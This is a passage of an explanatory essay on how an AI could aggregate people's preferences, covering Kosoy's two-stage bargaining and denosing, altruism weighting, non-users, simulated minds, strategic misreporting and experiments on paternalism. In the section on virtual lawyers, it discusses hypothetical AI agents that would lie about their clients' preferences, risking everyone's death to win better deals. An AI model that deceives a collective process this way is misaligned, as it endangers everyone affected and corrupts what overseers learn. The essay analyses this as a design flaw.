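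Simon, Saari and Keller (2020) report in *Interdependent Altruistic Preference Models* that Bell and Keeney would use only people's personal values, which avoids double counting and the loop in which Joan's value depends on Dan's and Dan's on Joan's. Simon and colleagues prefer to keep each person's full concern for the other, and show that the loop has a solution in most cases. The restaurant story doesn't favor either approach, because Joan and Dan went wrong by guessing each other's tastes badly. Someone who knew those tastes would have chosen the Thai restaurant with or without counting their concern for each other.

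Even when the loop has a solution, though, the solution can give the most caring person less weight. Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, imagined five siblings. One of them, Primus, gives each of his siblings' utilities a weight of 0.2, while the other four give each sibling's utility a weight of 0.1. These full utilities include each sibling's concern for the rest. If we solve the loop and add up all five, Primus's own life gets a weight of about 1.77 and each of the others' lives gets about 1.94, so Primus counts for about 8% less because he cares more about his siblings.

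The effect is much larger if Primus adopts everyone's utility as his own. Suppose the others care only about themselves, and Primus replaces his utility with the average of all five. If a planner now averages the siblings' utilities, his own life appears only in his own utility, with a weight of a fifth, and that utility is itself only a fifth of the average. His life ends up with

$$\frac15\times\frac15=4\%$$

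of the total weight. Each of the others has 24%, made up of 20% from their own utility and 4% from his. If he had stayed selfish, each of the five would have had 20%.

Demski thinks of utilitarianism as a coalition that everyone can join, and he didn't want it to punish people for caring about its members before they joined. He wanted the rules to be fair to the agent "before" altruism, who chose to take other people's utilities into account. A related problem is that if a coalition gives each newcomer half the weight and its existing members the other half, everyone has a reason to join last. Taking a fresh average over all the members solves that problem, but it leaves Primus with 4%.

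A commenter thought no correction was needed. Primus gets part of what he wants whenever the others do well, so a group that aims to satisfy preferences should care less about his separate interests. If this encourages people to be selfish, the commenter thought, a theory of strategic action should fix that, not the utility function. This reply is fair if only Primus's overall satisfaction matters. But his toothache hurts as much as anyone else's, and the average gives relieving it a sixth of the weight.

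Demski tentatively proposed that people's concern for others should count only those others' personal preferences and ignore whom they care about. That breaks the loop, and the four siblings then care about Primus as much as they do about each other. But in a plain sum, his life still has a weight of only 1.4, against 1.5 for each of theirs, because he gives more concern than he receives. Equal weights require leaving out the concern altogether, which denosing does when utilities are additive.

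Stage one is therefore fair to Primus as he was before he cared about anyone, but the procedure as a whole is less fair to him. In the earlier split, altruistic Ann started stage two with half the resources and ended with 14%. She was glad to give the rest away, but a selfish Ann deciding whether to become altruistic would see only that she would lose most of her share. Whether this is an objection depends on whether the altruist was ever selfish. Someone who chose to become altruistic as part of a deal might reasonably feel cheated, but a mother who has always loved her son never made that choice, so there is no earlier self to compensate.

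### People and animals who aren't users

Users can speak for themselves, so ignoring Ann's concern for Fay still leaves Fay's own preferences in the bargaining. People born later can't do this, and neither can animals. Their lives are part of $y$, and they affect the agreement only through what users want for them. The Devil's buttons show how much depends on this:

| Everyone else | Your correction | You prefer | Who objects to A |
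|---|---|---|---|
| Users | Ordinary | A | Everyone else |
| Not users | Ordinary | B | You |
| Not users | Strong | A | Nobody |

Strong denosing is therefore far more dangerous for altruists' beneficiaries when those beneficiaries aren't users. Suppose a sadist would gain 1 from creating a mind that suffers out of his sight, and Dora, who worries about such suffering, would lose 3. If we add their utilities, the total is −2 and the AI doesn't create the mind. If strong denosing removes Dora's loss from the sum, the total is +1 and the AI creates the mind in stage one. Neither total includes the mind's own suffering. Dora can object again in stage two, but by then she has to offer the sadist something to make him stop.

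The argument about double counting also applies differently to people who aren't users, because the concern of others is the only weight they have, while a user already has a weight of one. If 1,000 users each care about a future child a thousandth as much as about themselves, the child counts as much as one user. If each cares a hundredth as much, the child counts as much as ten users, and if nobody cares, the child doesn't count at all. Removing the users' concern would end the over-counting only by giving the child no weight.

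Bergstrom notes a similar difficulty with endangered species, since people may value whooping cranes they never expect to see. A survey could ask what you would pay if the cranes depended on you alone, or what tax you would accept on yourself and people like you. He thinks the second question is the right one, and Kosoy's bargaining works similarly. Suppose a reserve for cranes costs 100, and each of 1,000 users values it at 0.2. No user would pay the full cost alone, but if they share it equally, each pays 0.1 and gains 0.1 overall. Because the cranes belong to $y$, users with the ordinary correction can agree on the reserve in stage one.

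Kosoy gave two reasons for restricting users to people alive at the AI's launch. The AI can identify and keep track of only people who already exist, and its builders need only existing people's support. She argued that if existing people want future people to be treated well, that wish is already in their utility functions, so they have nothing to worry about.

Her first reason is a strong one for excluding people who aren't born yet. Who will exist depends on what the users agree to, so the AI can't list future people as parties before the outcome is known. But this reason doesn't exclude animals, many of which will be alive at the launch. Her second reason does exclude animals, but it would also exclude babies, whom she counts as users even though no builder needs their support. It is a reason to expect people to accept the AI, and it doesn't show that animals or future people matter less.

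Making animals users might not help them much either. Demski observed that bargaining tends to favour those who can do more harm, and animals can do less harm to us than we can to them. He disliked how close this comes to "might makes right". He considered weighting animals by the degree to which we can view them as having preferences, if anyone could quantify that.

Kosoy's reassurance about future people also conflicts with another of her assumptions. She expects private utopias to suit most users because people care little about what happens far away. If so, they will also care little about what another user does to the people he creates in his own utopia, and those people will have few defenders.

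The commenter who questioned her about this also worried that being treated well might include having a say in later decisions. Suppose the users share power with the next generation, except for a tenth who insist on keeping theirs. If this happens in every generation, the fraction of power still open to newcomers after $n$ generations is $0.9^n$, which is below half after seven generations and below a tenth after 22. The commenter concluded that we might have to give future people an equal say from the start or not at all.

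Kosoy replied that the bargaining happens only once, so the tenth would keep only their original share. She doubted that any alternative would avoid bigger problems. The commenter then largely withdrew the objection. If there were a better way to share power over time, the users could be expected to agree to it in the first round of bargaining. But it would have to be better for the users, who might see little value in giving people born later a say in their own future, even if those people would value it greatly.

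## Two assumptions: separate lives and known utilities

So far we have assumed that each user has a separate life and that the AI knows everyone's utility function. But if Ann's experiences include something that happens to Ben, we can't hold her life fixed while we vary his. And if people can gain by misreporting what they want, the AI will correct utility functions that they don't actually have.

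### One life inside another

The commenter who questioned Kosoy about strong denosing also raised a problem with copies. Suppose Bob wants to experience in every detail a simulation of Steve suffering. Fixing Bob's experience history then also fixes what a copy of Steve goes through.

If the copy is just part of Bob's experience, Bob decides what happens to it. The first agreement then includes the suffering, and Steve can only try to bargain it away in stage two. This is worse for Steve than the case of OldSteve, whose unobserved suffering belonged to $y$, so that Steve's objection to it counted in stage one. Here the suffering belongs to Bob's history, and the operator calculates Steve's corrected utility as if Bob were experiencing whatever Steve would like best.

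We could treat the copy as a user instead. Bob's corrected utility would then be calculated as if the copy suffered as he wishes, even though the AI gives it the life Steve would want for it. In the commenter's example, someone who wants to experience Hitler suffering instead gets a Hitler living out his wildest fantasies. That person's corrected utility would be at its maximum, even though they find the result horrible.

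A person might also want to *become* the sufferer. Suppose Bob is tired of his own life, thinks Steve deserves to suffer, and is content to wake up tomorrow as a suffering Steve. He might even clone himself $10^{10}$ times first and have every clone do the same. Denosing is meant to keep preferences about one's own experience, and this looks like one, so the commenter thought the AI might have to rule it out separately.

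The AI could forbid simulations of users, but the commenter doubted that anyone could draw a principled line. An ordinary mind may already consist of parts with experiences of their own, in which case Joe's decisions about his life would also be decisions about theirs. Kosoy replied that only Joe is a user, so his parts have no claims in the bargaining.

That answer helps less if users later become parts of something larger, which the commenter thought many people's ideal futures might involve. Suppose Ann and Ben merge their minds ten years after the launch. From then on they share one stream of experience, so Ann's history determines the rest of Ben's. The operator would still vary Ben's whole history, so it would evaluate Ann's merged life alongside a separate life for Ben that couldn't exist.

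### Kosoy's suggested repair

Kosoy thought a rigorous treatment would need a variant of infra-Bayesian physicalism, her theory of how an agent can reason about a world that contains it. The theory describes a world by the computations that run in it and their results, and an agent can have preferences about those computations as well as its own observations.

In this framework, a new operator would put other users' minds out of scope for Bob. It would maximise his utility over whether the program that makes up Steve's mind is running and what that program computes. Almost anything Bob sees could then count as Steve suffering, because the maximisation allows it to be interpreted as a simulation of Steve. Bob's corrected utility would be about as high if he stared at a wall as if Steve really suffered, so he would have no reason in stage one to ask for Steve to suffer.

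The commenter suspected that Bob could get around this by referring to Steve indirectly. Bob might want to experience Steve suffering, with strong evidence that it really is Steve. That evidence is part of Bob's own history, which the operator holds fixed, and good enough evidence may require actually running the simulation. An operator that ignored such indirect references would also ignore harmless wishes, such as wanting to spend an evening with an old friend rather than an imitation. The commenter granted that this would matter only in stage one, since stage two uses the original utilities and can recover anything both people want.

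Kosoy was "cautiously optimistic" that a suitable operator exists, but said the repair was unfinished. Her theory included a monotonicity principle, which she said creates bigger problems than it would solve here. Roughly, an agent that follows the principle can never judge that running one more computation makes things worse. Neither Dora nor Steve could then object to the existence of suffering minds.

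### Status, thermostats and classmates

Lives also overlap in ordinary ways. Suppose all Ann wants from a race is to win it. If we describe her outcome as her finishing place, this is a preference about her own life, and denosing keeps it. If we describe her outcome as her time instead, denosing evaluates each time as if everyone else had been slower. Every time then counts as a win, so she appears not to care about the race at all.

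Kosoy's experience histories support the first description, since Ann experiences winning. Dai asked how isolated private utopias could suit people who spend so much of their lives competing for status. Kosoy replied that each utopia could contain created people, and that in her own ideal world she would be among the top on desirable dimensions where not everyone can be. Created rivals could give every user that experience, but they can't give Ann the admiration of the people she grew up with, if that is what she wants.

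Shared goods are easier to handle. Suppose Ann and Ben share an office, and she likes it at 18 degrees while he likes it at 24. Each preference is about the person's own experience, so denosing leaves both alone, and stage one finds a compromise.

School places are harder, because students may choose a school for the classmates they expect to have there. Suppose Ann values her favourite school at 3 and Ben's favourite at 2, and being at the same school as Ben adds 2. Ben's preferences mirror hers. If an outcome lists only which school each of them attends, the corrected utilities treat the company as fixed, and stage one sends them to different schools, where each gets only 3. Stage two can improve on this by tossing a coin to choose one of the two schools for both, which gives each an expected 4.5.

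We could include classmates in the description of Ann's experience, so that denosing keeps her wish to be with Ben. But denosing would also keep a white student's wish not to sit beside black students, which is the kind of preference Dworkin most wanted to exclude. Ann's and Ben's histories would also no longer be independent, since Ann can't sit beside Ben unless he sits beside her.

### How much separation sovereignty needs

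Mori's individual sovereignty condition requires society to defer to a person when only that person's prospects change. It doesn't determine the office temperature, because every change in temperature affects both people.

Sovereignty imposes no constraint when nobody's life can change alone, as in the earlier example of three houses. Mori calls such a set of feasible outcomes *totally disconnected*. His third theorem recovers the weighted sum of self-regarding utilities if the set is *connected*, meaning that we can get from any outcome to any other by changing one person's life at a time.

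School places are like houses: the set is totally disconnected if there are exactly as many seats as students, and connected if there are more seats than students. The set is also totally disconnected when people are choosing partners and care about everyone's match, because Ann can't change partners without changing someone else's life.

Some cases fall in between. Take three people and three houses, and add three outcomes in which Ann and Ben share house A while Carl lives in any of the three. Each person's preferences now determine their self-regarding utility. But changing one life at a time never leads to the outcome with Ann in B, Ben in C and Carl in A. Society can therefore give that outcome an arbitrarily large bonus without violating anyone's sovereignty.

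Now give each person a separate house again, and suppose Ann's utility is 2 in house A, 1 in B and 0 in C. Mori shows that at least two explanations fit:

| Ann's house | Ann's utility | Explanation 1: own house | Explanation 1: others' houses | Explanation 2: own house | Explanation 2: others' houses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | −2 |

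In the first explanation, Ann likes house A and doesn't care where the others live. In the second, she would most like C for herself, but feels even more strongly about which houses the other two get. Her choices among the possible allocations would be the same either way. But if we apply the operator to every combination of houses, including impossible ones, she ends up wanting A most under the first explanation and C under the second.

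An AI that has seen only Ann's choices among these allocations can't tell which correction is right. A fourth house would help, because she could then choose between A and C while the others stayed where they were. The AI could also ask her about impossible allocations, but Mori cites Fishburn's remark that people may have difficulty imagining infeasible outcomes and forming preferences over them. So the AI might be unable to correct Ann's utility even if she answered every question honestly.

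### What a user can gain by lying

Kosoy acknowledged that users would have an incentive to misrepresent their utilities. For example, suppose the prude and the lewd reader each have a copy of the book. If both report honestly, the procedure ends with only the prude reading, which is worth 2 to the lewd reader. If the lewd reader instead claims that the prude's reading is worth only 1 to him, Nash's rule gives him more in exchange for giving up his own copy. The prude still reads for certain, but the lewd reader now also reads with probability ¼. His true utility rises to 2.25, and the prude's falls from −1 to −1.5.

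The lewd reader can also lie about his own life. Suppose he finds the book dull and would lose 0.1 by reading it. If he says so, stage one leaves both copies unread, and no trade in stage two would benefit the prude. If he pretends he would gain 1 from reading, stage one gives him the book. The prude then agrees to read his own copy if the lewd reader doesn't read his. The lewd reader never opens the book and gets 2 instead of 0.

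Stage one protects private choices from other people's disapproval, so a user can gain by inventing a private choice that others will make concessions to prevent. I think this is a serious weakness in the two-stage procedure.

### Lawyers for everyone

Kosoy suggested giving each user a virtual AI lawyer, which would submit whatever report served its client best. Users would have no reason to lie to their own lawyers, and skilled bargainers would have no advantage. She admitted that the result wouldn't be the optimal bargaining solution.

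Dai replied that the lawyers would have the same incentive to lie that their clients have. A lawyer could claim that its client considers some outcomes worse than death, even though the client would accept them, to rule them out and get a better one. If several lawyers did this, there might be no possible agreement left, and everyone would die. Each lawyer would weigh this risk to its client against the gain, and would ignore the harm to everybody else. Dai concluded that the probability of everyone dying has to be above zero.

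For example, suppose Ann and Ben divide one unit of resources, their utilities equal their shares, and death is worth 0 to each. Each lawyer states the smallest share its client will accept. If both claims can be met, each client gets the claimed minimum plus half of whatever is left. Otherwise everyone dies. If Ann's lawyer thinks that Ben's claim is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, then claiming $m$ gives Ann an expected share of

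$$\frac{(1-m)(1+3m)}{4}.$$

This is highest at $m=\tfrac13$. If she honestly claimed 0, she would get $\tfrac14$ on average. Claiming $\tfrac13$ raises her average to $\tfrac13$, with a one in three chance that everyone dies.

Dai added that a milder fallback would make the lawyers bolder. If failure left Ann with the equivalent of a fifth of the unit, her lawyer's best claim would be about 0.47, with a 47% chance of failure. This counts against starting from a random user's ideal, since most people would rather live under that ideal than die.

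His conclusion depends on the lawyers being unsure of each other's claims. If Ann's lawyer knew that Ben's would claim a third, it could safely claim two thirds. Very capable lawyers might often predict each other's claims, but they could hardly be certain when they know different things about their clients.

Kosoy agreed that lawyers weren't a very satisfactory solution, and listed some alternatives:

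- A less powerful AI could help to upload her mind, so that the main AI could learn her values by inspecting the upload.
- Such an AI could also develop perfect lie detectors, though she wasn't sure that they could detect self-deception.
- The main AI could learn from data recorded before anyone had a reason to influence it, if those data contain enough information.
- Its initial assumptions about human values could rule out the most blatant lies.
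- Someone might find a clever mechanism that makes honesty worthwhile. But most known mechanisms use money, which didn't seem applicable to her, and there are many impossibility theorems for mechanisms without it.

Data from before the AI existed would avoid lies aimed at it, but people already had reasons to mislead each other. Kosoy thinks that people's values are largely genetic, and that their moral reasoning mostly determines which values they pretend to have. Ruling out blatant lies is also risky, because a sincere antinatalist such as Carl could look like someone bluffing to get a better deal. If the AI also used extreme views to choose whom to correct more strongly, Carl would have a reason to hide his views.

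### When honesty is safe

A rule is *strategyproof* if nobody can do better by misreporting their preferences, whatever other people report. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite showed that if people may report any preferences and at least three outcomes are possible, the only strategyproof rule is to let one person dictate. Le Breton and Zaporozhets (2006), in *On the Equivalence of Coalitional and Individual Strategy-Proofness Properties*, call this basic result extremely disappointing.

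The situation is better if people's preferences have more structure. In *Separable Preferences, Strategyproofness, and Decomposability* (1999), Le Breton and Arunava Sen study outcomes made up of several components. They show that if preferences are strict, separable, and sufficiently varied, every strategyproof rule must be decomposable. *Decomposability and Strategy-proofness in Multidimensional Models* (2023) explains that a planner can then decide each component using only people's preferences about that component, and then combine the decisions.

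According to Mori's summary of Le Breton and Sen's result, when the components are people's lives, a rule is strategyproof if and only if each person dictates their own outcome. The "only if" part needs further conditions, because nobody can gain by lying to a planner who ignores every report or obeys a single dictator.

The "if" direction holds because Ben, who gets the life he asks for and has no say over anyone else's, gains nothing by asking for a life other than the one he wants. This can fail when people have a say over other lives. Suppose Ann votes on what happens to Carl, and wants Ben and Carl to be treated alike. Her best vote then depends on what Ben will get, so she has to guess what that will be.

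That difficulty disappears when Ann and Ben are the only people. Suppose Ben may read a book only if both of them say he should. If each has a definite view about whether Ben should read it, and that view doesn't depend on anything else, neither gains by lying. But Ann can still stop Ben from reading in private, so a procedure that gives people no reason to lie may still not be liberal.

When users don't compete for anything, stage one of Kosoy's procedure gives each of them the life they say they want. If the procedure ended there, it would be strategyproof. Stage two gives users an incentive to lie, because the stage-one agreement affects what they can demand in a trade.

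Even without stage two, people could coordinate their lies. Under Le Breton and Zaporozhets's definition, a group can manipulate a rule if its members can jointly misreport their preferences and all get an outcome they prefer. If each man decides only whether he reads the book, the prude can say he wants to read it and the lewd reader can say he doesn't. Both then get the trade that Gibbard's waivable rights would have given them, but either could still cheat the other by reporting his true preference.

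### What experiments can tell apart

Experimenters can isolate some preferences about other people by making sure a decision affects nobody else. Mori cites Jacobsson, Johannesson and Borgquist (2007), who let people donate either money or nicotine patches to a smoker with diabetes. The patient was willing to pay something for patches, but less than the market price, so would have preferred the money they cost. Yet people who could give only patches donated 40% more on average than people who could give only money. When people could give both, more than 90% of donations were patches. The results were similar for food stamps and exercise.

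Someone who only wanted the patient to have what he wanted would have given him cash. The donors seem to have valued his health, relative to money, more than he did. If so, they don't fit the assumption behind Mori's geometric weights that people want for others what the others want for themselves.

In *What Motivates Paternalism?*, Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels (2021) studied restrictions instead of gifts. They asked 303 people in Cologne to decide which payments a later participant could choose from. One menu offered €15 in six months, €2 today plus €12 in six months, or €4 today plus €2 in six months. The deciders could remove options or just advise against them, and their own pay didn't depend on their decisions. The later participant ranked all three options without knowing which were available, so removing one couldn't spare them any temptation.

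Across the main menus, the deciders removed the least patient option 32.7% of the time, the middle one 11.6% and the most patient one 5.1%. About 38% never removed anything in these rounds. In a separate task, 86% chose to increase another participant's payment at no cost to themselves, and this generous group removed the least patient option just as often as the rest. Harsanyi's argument from goodwill would leave the generous group's preferences for restricting others in place, while denosing would remove them.

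Some of these restrictions were based on mistaken beliefs. More patient deciders imposed more patience on others, but people overestimated how often others would choose as they did. Ambuehl and colleagues also found that deciders imposed less patience on participants who said they were content to be impatient than on those who said they were unhappy about it. An AI that inferred people's preferences from the restrictions alone could mistake a false belief about Ben for a lasting wish to control him.

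It can also be unclear whom a restriction is meant to help. *Paternalism in Groups* (2023) compares restrictions on choices that affect only the chooser with restrictions on how the chooser divides money between themselves and a sustainability cause. Someone who imposes the second kind may care about the environment and have no view about how the chooser should live. Ordinary denosing should keep the concern for the environment, at least where no user experiences the result, so the AI would need to know which motive the person had.

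*Free to Fail?* (Bartling, Cappelen and colleagues, 2023) studied people who could intervene when someone else was mistaken about the available choices. Urban (2025), in *VoxEu Column on Paternalistic Preferences*, reports that the study's 14,000 American participants strongly supported providing information but often resisted taking away the person's freedom to choose. Bartling and colleagues estimate that about half of the participants were "welfarists" and about a third were "libertarian paternalists", who want to help people without restricting their choices. A utility function that depends only on what Ben ends up with can't represent what the libertarian paternalists care about, because it has the same value whether he chose the outcome or had it forced on him.
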